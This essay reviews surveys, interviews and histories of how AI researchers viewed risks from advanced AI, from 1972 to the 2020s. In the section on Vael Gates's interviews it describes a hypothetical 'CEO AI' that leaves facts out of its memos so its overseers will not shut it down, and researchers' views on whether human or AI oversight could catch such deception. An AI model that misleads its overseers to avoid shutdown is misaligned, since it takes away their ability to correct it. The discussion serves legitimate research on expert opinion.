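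They were also fairly optimistic about AI's effect on society. KDnuggets' *Optimism about AI improving society is high, but drops with experience* reported that in July 2017, 59% of 588 voters thought AI and automation would make society better and 14% thought they would make it worse. Optimism was above 60% among people with less than four years' experience of building AI systems and significantly lower among people with more. The shares who were unsure or expected no significant change showed no clear trend with experience, so experienced developers must have been more likely to expect a worse society. KDnuggets compared them with the climate scientists whom politicians ignored in the 1970s. But experienced developers are also older and may do different jobs, which could explain the difference. KDnuggets also didn't ask what voters feared, so those worried about surveillance would have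 chosen the same answer as those worried about unemployment.

An open web poll has no known response rate, because nobody knows how many readers ignored the question. A random sample of 255 people would usually be accurate to within about six percentage points, but a sample of volunteers may be less accurate. In 2020, 69% of the voters worked in industry or for themselves and only 6%, about 37 people, worked in academia, so the polls are poor evidence about the academics who published at KDD. They are more useful for comparing answers to the same question in different years, if the same sorts of people keep voting.

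Most of the polls that KDnuggets lists for 2014 to 2021 are about software, salaries and the size of datasets. In a poll reported in January 2018, the median voter in most regions expected AGI in 21 to 50 years. In another, from November 2018, about 85% said it was always or frequently important that people could understand a machine learning model. None of the listed polls is about discrimination, by then an established subject in data mining.

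### Müller and Bostrom's poll of four groups

Nick Bostrom wanted evidence on expert opinion for *Superintelligence*, so in 2012 and 2013 he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to four groups. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts later used a more demanding definition, while Toby Walsh reused this one for his 2017 survey. Müller and Bostrom asked when HLMI would arrive, whether machines far better than any human would follow, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

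| Group | Replies | Year for a 50% chance of HLMI (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Chance effect is "on balance bad" (mean) | Chance of "existential catastrophe" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 13% | 6% |
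| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summarised the last two columns as about a one in three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. But 115 of the 170 replies came from two groups of people who had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. These groups put the combined chance at 35% and 36%. The Greek researchers put it at 19% and the most cited authors at 21%, so one in five better summarises what researchers outside those conferences thought.

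The most cited authors gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, close to the 9% that conference authors gave an extremely bad outcome in 2016. This comparison shows no sign that eminent researchers were more dismissive than their students, but it depends on only 29 people.

Some people probably did not answer the survey because they disliked the subject. The invitation said that the results would appear in Bostrom's book, whose subtitle includes the word "Dangers". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 people who had not replied and urged them by email to respond. Three did, and the two from the most cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues did. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that sceptics had been less likely to answer,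 but 25 of the 28 still had not replied.

At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched AI as a field, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. In 1972, four decades before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial".

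### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni complained that Bostrom relied on such surveys for his evidence about when human-level AI would arrive, and decided to ask a more clearly qualified group. In March 2016 the AI association AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers who have usually made major contributions for at least ten years. Its only question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

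| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline denying that experts considered superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He argued that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the fellows did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future.

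Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on that year's survey of conference authors, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and then drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. Bostrom had never claimed that it was close, and thought that the experts in his own surveys gave too little probability to late dates.

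This objection is correct. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years with a 20% chance of catastrophe would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 300 years with no danger. Only the 20 fellows who answered "never" had ruled out the superintelligence that worried Bostrom, and any number of the other 60 might have feared it. The answers also leave out uncertainty, since a fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would still have chosen "more than 25 years".

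Dafoe and Russell overstated their own case too. They suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have said that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was "inevitable", but a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable. They also pointed to Bostrom's poll of the most cited researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That poll had 29 respondents, so more than half could be as few as 15 people, and an outcome that is "on balance bad" need not be a catastrophe.

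The dispute about the data reflected a deeper disagreement about how much a distant danger matters. Dafoe and Russell wrote that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison is a good argument against dismissing a danger simply because it is more than 25 years away. It is a weaker argument for acting at once, because people already knew in 2016 that cutting emissions would help with climate change, and they were much less sure what would help with superintelligence. Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions ignored the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors. Dafoe and Russell answered that an engineer who studies nuclear meltdowns is not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity.

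Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more, but not urgent. In a brief reply to Dafoe and Russell in November 2016, he apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that his poll had provided "unique data". He did not respond to the objection that he had never asked about danger.

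His poll is still good evidence for the narrower claim that news stories presenting superintelligence as imminent did not represent the senior researchers who replied. Hardly any of them thought it was likely within 25 years. The six fellows who gave the earliest estimate chose a period that began in March 2026 and ends in 2041.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who build systems that translate, summarise and write text. In May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released, respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 controversial statements. The survey targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. About 6,323 people qualified, and 327 (5%) took part.

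The organisers recruited through Twitter, mailing lists, personal emails and stickers at a conference, so the sample is not random. About 37% of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter. US residents were overrepresented, making up 58% of respondents but 35% of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics. People living in Asia or the Pacific made up 8% of respondents, compared with 26% of members. Respondents were fairly senior, with 41% working as faculty or senior managers.

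People could agree, agree weakly, disagree weakly or disagree. There was no neutral answer, although they could decline to take a side. The percentages leave out those who declined and count weak agreement as agreement, so someone who was barely persuaded counts as much as someone who was certain. Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, which is why the organisers called it a "metasurvey". The table gives the results for the statements about AGI, major risks and ethics:

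| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, its benefits and its risks should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
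| NLP research has been good for the world | 89% | 73% |
| NLP research will be good for the world | 87% | 71% |
| Releasing a system that is easy to misuse is unethical | 59% | 57% |
| Ethics can conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Predicting people's psychological characteristics is inherently unethical | 48% | 55% |
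| The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | 60% | 58% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |

The AGI statement, with 58% support, covered benefits as well as risks, and each respondent used their own definition of AGI, so the figure does not measure fear. Respondents could also agree with the statement about the Industrial Revolution, which concerned labour automation, without expecting the change to be bad. It had by far the most support of the four statements about AGI and major risks. As at NIPS in 2015, researchers agreed more readily that AI would transform work than that it posed more extreme dangers.

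The 36% agreement with the catastrophe statement is hard to interpret. Some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues therefore thought 36% understated how many were seriously concerned. But "plausible" may mean a chance of only 1%. The statement also covers both a machine that escapes human control and a faulty warning system that triggers a missile launch, so someone who feared only unreliable systems could agree with it.

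In the survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors that summer, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. Language researchers may have been less worried, although the statement they were asked about covered only this century, while the conference authors' question had no deadline. Even among language researchers who expected NLP research to do good, 32% thought a catastrophe was plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not expect it to.

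Only 25% of the language researchers thought better data and more accurate models could, in principle, solve the main ethical problems of current systems. Better data could fix the errors that "Gender Shades" had exposed, but most respondents evidently didn't see such errors as the main problems. A majority also believed that people who release easily misused systems share some of the blame for the misuse, but only 41% wanted governments to regulate the technology. Some respondents said their answer on regulation depended on whether it covered research or only products.

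### What language researchers expected of one another

On AGI, the average guesses were very close to the real answers, and Michael and colleagues concluded that the community knew the subject was controversial. That may give the community too much credit, because people with no idea what their colleagues think will probably guess about 50%, and the real figures were 57% and 58%. The average guess about catastrophe is better evidence that researchers knew their colleagues' views, because it was 37%, which was almost exactly right and well below 50%.

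Individual respondents also made large errors, which the averages hide. They chose one of five ranges, such as 20–40%, and the organisers treated each range as its midpoint. According to Michael and colleagues, people who were "completely confident" in their guesses had the largest average error of any group, about 21 percentage points. Those who were only "slightly confident" had the smallest, at 18.5 points.

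On ethics, respondents estimated their colleagues' views accurately on misuse and carbon emissions but poorly on several other statements. They underestimated by 16 percentage points how many colleagues thought that NLP was good for the world. Uncertainty could explain this. Suppose that 90% of people agree with a statement. If half the respondents know this and choose the top range, whose midpoint is 90%, while the other half have no idea and choose the middle range, the average guess is 70%, even though nobody holds a false belief about their colleagues.

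The same explanation works less well for the statement about data and accuracy. Respondents guessed, on average, that 47% agreed with it, but 25% did. For guessing to produce that average, about 85% of respondents would have had to guess the middle, assuming everyone who knew the answer chose the right range. More likely, many really believed their colleagues saw ethics as a matter of better data. A researcher who held that false belief might have avoided proposing a broader approach to fairness, expecting reviewers to dismiss it.

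Michael and colleagues also found clusters of opinions that tended to go together. One combined the views that AGI deserved priority, that releasing easily misused systems was unethical, and that carbon emissions were a major concern. Women were more likely than men to hold the last two views, and 46% of women thought an AI catastrophe was plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents. These results do not fit a simple division between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones. But the cluster explained only 5.5% of the variation in the answers. A larger cluster, which explained 11.7%, linked the belief that language models can understand language with a lack of concern about their carbon footprint.

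## Research interviews with scientists and engineers

The surveys of conference authors show how many researchers took Stuart Russell's problem seriously, but not what they were thinking when they answered. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the problem for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates chose 92 of them at random from NeurIPS or ICML 2021 submissions, and other people recommended the remaining five.

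Of the 97 interviews, 86 belonged to an academic study. The 11 people interviewed for the other project were paid more and agreed in advance that Gates could publish their anonymised transcripts. They included the five recommended researchers, who were generally more senior. Gates (2022) noted in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that these five had thought "uncommonly much" about AI alignment, research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Most of the 97 interviewees were early in their careers, and the median age was about 30. Two-thirds worked only in universities, and 57 worked in the United States.

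### The script and the tags

Gates began by asking interviewees what excited and worried them most about AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more. Gates then described the progress from AlexNet to GPT-3 and asked whether anyone would ever build a system general enough to do a chief executive's job and, if so, when. Gates used this imaginary "CEO AI" to introduce two arguments.

The alignment argument is close to Russell's first premise. Someone tells the CEO AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn all these wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise. Gates asked interviewees what they thought of the claim that very intelligent machines will be dangerous because they will pursue something slightly different from what their designers meant.

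The instrumental-incentive argument is a version of Russell's coffee robot. People must approve the CEO AI's big plans, and they ask for a one-page memo about each. The AI predicts that certain facts would lead people to shut it down, which would reduce the expected profit, so it leaves those facts out. Like the coffee robot, it has no survival instinct. But this version is harder to answer, because the people in charge still have a working off switch and don't know that they should use it.

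Toward the end of an interview, Gates asked whether people had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, and whether they would work on alignment. Some interviews ran out of time before reaching these questions, and Gates skipped some of the questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested or frustrated.

To count the answers, an assistant read the transcripts and tagged what people had said with short labels. Gates sometimes corrected the tags but did not check them all systematically. One person could receive several tags, even contradictory ones.

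### The risks that researchers named first

In a seminar talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) listed the worries that interviewees raised in reply to the opening question. They included bias, privacy, surveillance, systems that nobody can explain, manipulation through social media, military uses, attacks on fragile systems, and misuse by companies and governments. Some feared for their own field, where industry might push academics out or funding might collapse again. Most interviewees had never thought about AI 50 years ahead.

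These answers are a better guide to researchers' everyday worries than press interviews in which the journalist asked about killer robots. The recruitment email mentioned the "largest benefits and risks of AI" but not AI safety, so participants could prepare but had no hint about which risk interested Gates.

Later in the conversations, 17 people said misuse was a bigger problem than a machine with the wrong goal, and 11 said humanity faced greater risks than AGI. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and several researchers brought up the war. Gates thought the war might have made them more worried about threats to humanity's existence.

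### How many accepted the arguments

At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 researchers said that people would eventually build AGI. Of these, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years, 40% a date 50 to 200 years away and 18% a later one, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer. Thirty researchers said at some point that it would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date.

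Many people gave mixed answers to the two arguments as well:

| Argument | Gave an answer | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 | 51 |

Of the 95 people who answered about the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. The analysis counted anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, which gives 58%. Counting only people who never called it invalid gives at most 37 out of 95, or 39%. The same calculation for instrumental incentives lowers the share from 60% to at most 44%, so these numbers don't support an estimate more precise than "about half".

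Gates's impression doesn't quite match the tags. In the June talk, which covered the 86 academic interviews, Gates said researchers were "much less agreeable" about instrumental incentives than about the earlier questions. In the final count, 55 people accepted each argument. The 11 additional interviews may explain part of the difference. The tagging may also contribute, because it counts a hesitant "that seems like it might happen" the same as firm agreement.

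Researchers who worked on present-day risks were among the most receptive to the alignment argument. The analysis grouped researchers in fairness, privacy, robustness and interpretability with a few who worked on long-term safety. Of the 17 people in this group, 14 (82%) accepted the argument, compared with 43% of computer vision researchers. The sample is small, but it provides no evidence that studying bias makes people dismissive of loss of control.

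*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) also found that people who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities. This is weak evidence, because the analysis tested several hundred correlations without correcting for how many it tested, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance.

### Why researchers disagreed

People who thought AGI would never arrive most often said they could not see current progress leading to it. Others said that creativity or human biology was special, that intelligence needs a body, or that people would first have to understand the brain. Gates often answered that evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and that engineers are usually faster than evolution.

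A common objection to the alignment argument was that normal progress would solve the problem. Gates found this confusing and doubted that the companies building such systems had the right incentives. The objection is reasonable for faults that people notice, since a company loses customers when its product keeps doing the wrong thing. It is less convincing for the CEO AI's memo, because the people who approve the plans see a good memo and a profitable company. Another common objection, that engineers will test systems before releasing them, has the same weakness.

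Some researchers pointed out that people are not aligned with one another either. Gates replied that most people have little power and share a biology and much of their culture, while a machine's values could be far stranger. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist in Toronto, had similar worries about people and machines. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he feared "some runaway event of more powerful machines" but was "also just worried about our normal institutions". He thought governments could already create a permanent dictatorship, and that AI would make it easier for them to control people.

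Duvenaud also connected job loss with loss of control. Civilisation currently needs people to run it, even in terrible jobs, and Duvenaud expected people who stopped being useful to lose their power too. Duvenaud thought white-collar workers might start to lose out within five or ten years, but that it could well take a decade or two longer. Duvenaud was more critical of the news coverage of algorithmic unfairness than of the software. Colleagues who used machine learning had read about COMPAS and assumed that its makers had deliberately built a racist algorithm. They learned only years later that the makers had faced a trade-off between competing standards of fairness.

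The most common reply to the instrumental-incentive argument was that nobody would give a machine such an objective. An anonymous computational neuroscientist, in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), called the danger "very dependent on the objective function that you select", and found it ridiculous that a CEO AI would maximise profit instead of people's happiness. Minutes earlier, the researcher had "completely" agreed with the alignment argument, doubting that a society or even a single company could agree on what the objective should be. These answers are compatible, because profit may be an especially bad choice, but choosing a better objective offers little protection if nobody can write down a good one.

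The neuroscientist used adversarial examples to explain the danger, and thought that a system that deals with people over a long period would have many more ways to go wrong than one that only labels pictures. This argument is based on unreliability, but its conclusion is close to Russell's, and it doesn't assume that a machine would try to stay switched on.

Another interviewee, quoted in readers' comments on the transcripts that Gates published, was sceptical because of how GPT-3 behaved. GPT-3 had learned from text by huge numbers of people and seemed to switch between personalities. The interviewee imagined that one of these personalities wanted to kill everyone, and asked how much "the fact that it's not the only personality" would interfere with its ability to carry out a plan. This was a good question about GPT-3, which had trouble staying on one subject. One reader replied that the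 incoherence also made GPT-3 less useful, so developers would try to remove it for commercial reasons.

Many researchers trusted human oversight, or a second AI that would watch the first, much as Yann LeCun had in 2019. Gates thought some oversight was essential but warned that a machine that reasons better than its supervisors could deceive them. Others said people could physically stop the machine, or avoid telling it that it could be shut down. Gates expected a capable system to work out for itself that it could be shut down, but acknowledged that no existing system behaved like this.

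Gates had the most sympathy for the objection that nobody can predict how a future system will fail until it is closer to being built. Someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s could not have done much about it, because they knew nothing about deep learning. Gates thought it would make sense to wait if AGI were 300 years away. This is close to Andrew Ng's argument about Mars, and whether it is a good reason for inaction depends mainly on when AGI will arrive. Gates thought that might happen in 10, 20 or 40 years, but most of the researchers who expected AGI did not mention a date within 50 years.

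### From agreement to research

Of the researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and many of those could not have defined it. A neuroscientist described AI safety as a set of algorithms or protocols to ensure that a system does what it is supposed to do, a definition that covers much ordinary engineering.

Gates has answers from 55 people about working on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three already did such work. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more, or needed a more specific research question or an incentive. People who were not interested gave three main kinds of reason:

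- It was not their problem, because they had other priorities, interests and skills.
- They would need to see examples of the problem in current systems.
- They were not at the forefront of the relevant research and would be a poor fit.

The neuroscientist, who accepted much of the argument, gave the first of these reasons. Alignment was "something to get to eventually", after "my own interests and priorities", unless someone showed that dangerous systems were close or that the neuroscientist's own work was contributing to them. Many survey respondents who called Russell's problem important but thought other work more valuable may have felt the same way.

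Interviewees who accepted the alignment argument were about as willing to work on alignment as those who did not. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested or already involved, compared with 31% of the others. But Gates usually did not ask people who had rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment, so those who did get the question were probably unusually open to it. For the same reason, the 13 interested people do not show that 24% of researchers were interested. They were 13% of everyone interviewed.

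### What the follow-up can show

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed the 86 participants in the academic study, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take a new action in their work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

Of the people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. The questions in the email were yes-or-no, so a "lasting effect" could mean that someone had become more worried or had found a better reason not to worry. Similarly, a "new action" could be an afternoon of reading or a change of research topic.

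The study also had no comparison group. Between the interviews and the email, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which generates images from text, and Google and DeepMind presented the general-purpose models PaLM and Gato. These announcements could have changed researchers' beliefs even without the interviews. To separate the two effects, Gates could have randomly assigned half of the participants to an equally long conversation about another topic, such as AI in medicine, and then sent everyone the same email.

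Gates argued for a position as well as asking questions. Gates often replied when people objected, and later recommended the transcripts to anyone who wanted to do outreach among AI researchers. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* compares the conversations to therapy and suggests that the relationship between the two people affects how open they are, apart from the quality of the arguments. After 50 minutes with a friendly interviewer, a polite person may be reluctant to call the main argument worthless. An interview still has an advantage over a questionnaire, because people can raise a doubt, hear an answer and say why it does not satisfy them.

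Gates recalled that the response rate to the interview invitations was usually below 5%, far lower than in the conference surveys. At that rate, 92 interviews would have required more than 1,800 emails. Gates thought the people who replied tended to be sociable, to have time, or to want the money. This selection may affect the percentages more than the list of objections, which requires only a variety of interviewees.

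### Fairness and security in daily work

Gates mostly interviewed academics, who choose their own research topics. In two earlier studies, researchers asked people who built or protected products about the problems they dealt with at work.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams and surveyed 267 practitioners anonymously. Almost half of the survey respondents said their team had found a possible fairness problem in a product. These teams usually tried to fix the data first, while much of the academic literature was about changing the algorithm. Many also lacked the information that the academic methods required. For example, a company that does not record its customers' race cannot calculate a false positive rate for each racial group.

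Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, asked 28 organisations how they protected machine learning systems from attack. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools. The organisations worried more about data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a system learns from, than about subtly altered inputs like the panda picture. These answers support a complaint Justin Gilmer and colleagues had made two years earlier, that researchers were studying an attacker hardly anyone faced.

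Fairness was a bigger part of daily work than protection against attacks, at least among the people who took part. Product teams were already finding and trying to fix unfair behaviour, while most of the 28 organisations were still looking for guidance on security. Both studies probably attracted people who already cared about the subject, so neither shows what a typical company did. Security is also only one part of robustness. A team that tests its speech recogniser in a noisy room is working on robustness, even if it doesn't know about adversarial examples.

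Only three of the researchers Gates interviewed worked on long-term safety. The comparison with the other two studies is rough, because Gates asked about research careers and they asked about products. But product teams also had much less reason to work on long-term safety. Customers could complain when a face recognition system failed, and a bank lost money when someone fooled its fraud detector. In early 2022 no company had a product that hid facts from its managers to avoid being shut down, so engineers had no such problem to fix.

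## Histories and sociological studies of the communities

Researchers told Gates that their interests, their skills and the lack of examples kept them from working on alignment. People are less likely to tell an interviewer that they fear losing a grant or looking foolish. Historians and sociologists look for such reasons in letters, budgets and institutions, and some participants have written down what they remember. Several of these writers belong to one of the groups they describe, so readers have reason to check each explanation against the facts that fit it least well.

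### A meeting on Lake Como in 1972

In June 1972, ten men, nine from computing and one from a bank, spent five days in a villa on Lake Como discussing the social implications of machines about as intelligent as people. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives. Donald Michie organised it and gave the participants a questionnaire about a machine takeover, which he later sent to 67 computer scientists.

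The group listed several dangers: loss of control over systems too complex to understand, loss of freedom as machines took over decisions, "political megalomaniacs" with better tools for surveillance and coercion, and cut-throat competition between countries. They also discussed countermeasures, such as controlling access to large databases. They then signed a conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and made no commitments. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought it was "too early to speculate".

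Powell calls this disingenuous, since the participants had been speculating all week, and suggests two motives. The first was money, as Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh was about to suffer from the Lighthill report, a government-backed review that favored moving British funding from robots to practical applications. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting entirely about threats, including unemployment and military dangers. By the time it took place, the agenda also covered benefits, and the title had changed from the "social responsibility" of researchers to the "social implications" of their research. The second was faith in the technology. McCarthy expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies, which was a reason to build it first and settle the policies afterwards.

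The timing supports Powell's account of how the agenda changed. But fear for funding does not seem to explain the delay, since it should have made Michie the keenest to drop the subject, and he was the only one who continued to pursue it. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and proposed a university course. Most of the others worked outside Britain, where Lighthill had no say, yet they showed little interest.

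Whether it was too early to act depends on the remedy. Many of the harms the group predicted occurred, but through neural networks, which the group had not considered. Technical safeguards for the programs of 1972 would probably have been useless by the time those harms occurred. But governments could have started at once on rules about who may use a large database, or on the audits of computer programs that Michie recommended that November, because neither depends on how the software works.

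### Krueger's recollections

David Krueger, who began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, described a similar lack of interest in a memoir published in 2026. He had gone into AI largely because he feared human extinction. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. Most of them, he found, had not really thought about it. After *Superintelligence* came out, other researchers mocked him and accused him of fear-mongering. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, blamed the concerns on science fiction and sent the group an article criticising the 2015 open letter, although he also signed that letter. Krueger's reply started an email argument that ran to 66 messages.

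Krueger remembers that by about 2016 politeness had mostly replaced the mockery. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and tell him about their own work on computer vision. He thinks that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first safety workshops at leading conferences had made the subject more respectable.

Krueger's account is one advocate's recollection, about a decade after the events. He initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and he may remember his opponents' arguments as worse than they were. But the 2016 survey of conference authors fits his account of that year well, since most respondents called Stuart Russell's problem important but thought other work more valuable. No comparable survey exists from 2014, so the evidence for the earlier mockery is mostly personal memory.

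Krueger also says that deep learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the school that preferred logic and hand-written rules to learning from data. Having co-written the standard textbook may have counted against Russell with people who believed neural networks had just made much of it obsolete.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Krueger and Andrew Critch wrote that a more general reason for the silence was that computer science had no culture of evaluating the possible harms of new technology in its publications. This lack would have held back every framing, so it cannot explain why fairness did so much better than loss of control.

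### Activists, career advisers and engineers

Researchers sometimes acted together effectively. In March 2018 the public learned of Project Maven, in which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The same spring, 50 researchers refused to work with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project, and the university soon promised not to do such work.

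Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gives two reasons for these successes. AI researchers had a strong shared culture, because they attended the same few conferences and were used to running their own journals and websites. They were also hard and expensive to replace, which gave them leverage when they threatened to leave. A specialist with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Belfield also saw weaknesses, including low union membership, non-disclosure agreements and a growing supply of graduates who might not share the older researchers' values. He worked at the Cambridge centre that helped organise the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, so he was writing partly about his own colleagues.

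His explanation works for disputes with employers, but much less well for which danger researchers chose to study, because those who worried about biased software were just as hard to replace as those who worried about extinction.

Ahmed and colleagues studied how one AI safety community recruits and keeps its members in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They trace much of AI safety to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. In the typical path they describe, a computer science student joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence*, finds a web forum and takes a job at an AI company, where the forum's ideas influence what the student builds. Forecasts, research papers and competitions with cash prizes help hold the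 community together.

Ahmed told a workshop that these shared ideas had made the community very good at building a field, according to *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. Participants also discussed the drawback that outsiders may have no voice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about extinction left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

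In early 2022, only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, which suggests that this network had not spread the extinction framing widely through mainstream computer science. The network seems to have been better at recruiting newcomers than at reaching people who already had careers. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so their study cannot show how much its recruitment methods differ from the network's. Many people also work on safety outside the network. *AI Safety for Everyone* points to decades of engineering work on reliable systems, much of it unconnected with effective altruism.

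Andrus and colleagues compared three research communities and attributed their differences to the dangers each had inherited. The communities were safety, fairness and "human-in-the-loop autonomy", which studies robots and vehicles that work with or around people. Early robots had remote operators, so autonomy research borrowed from ergonomics, accident analysis and aerospace engineering. For example, a self-driving car changing lanes might plan around what other drivers will probably do, but keep in reserve a manoeuvre that engineers have mathematically proved safe if someone behaves unexpectedly. Safety researchers took their methods from forecasting and game theory, and fairness researchers took theirs from statistics and law.

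Such histories explain these communities' methods better than their worries. In 1971 and 1972, before any of the communities existed in its present form, Michie and his guests discussed unemployment, surveillance and loss of control as parts of one subject.

### The near-term and long-term dispute

By 2016, spokespeople for these communities were arguing in public. Baum (2016) reported that many AI researchers had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

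The ethics side's case begins with people whom software is already harming. Peter Asaro of The New School, in an essay excerpted by Public Seminar, gives the example of an algorithm that learns from past salaries and so offers a woman less than an equally qualified man. This harm has real victims and a known cause, and it can be fixed now. The second part of the case concerns corporate power. When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members reportedly included Nick Bostrom. Asaro doubts that the board discussed Google's main business, which was using people's data to target advertisements. He calls longtermism a form of "ethics washing", because a company can worry about superintelligence for years without changing a product. He may be right about the companies' motives, but longtermism could suit Google and still be true. The little that is known about the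 board also comes from a leak.

The safety side's case begins with the scale of the risk. Open Philanthropy argued around 2015 that people dominate other species because of their intelligence, and that animals suffer more from competition for resources than from malice. People could end up in the same position if machines became much more capable than they are. If the chance of extinction were only one in a thousand, which is a guess, the expected loss among eight billion people would be eight million lives. The safety side also argued that work has to start before the danger is visible. Bridge builders can rely on well-understood materials and a limited range of conditions, but an AI agent might work almost anywhere and improve too quickly for trial and error. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of "AI doomsday", argues for caring about both present and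 future risks. Open Philanthropy called parts of the argument highly speculative. It thought, for instance, that people might build useful tools without goals of their own long before they built agents.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, considered the divide between near-term and long-term work a mistake. They argued that people who worry about the long term should care about policies and collaborations that begin with today's problems, because these could affect how people handle much more capable systems. Those who work on present problems could in turn use the long-term group's forecasts and contingency plans.

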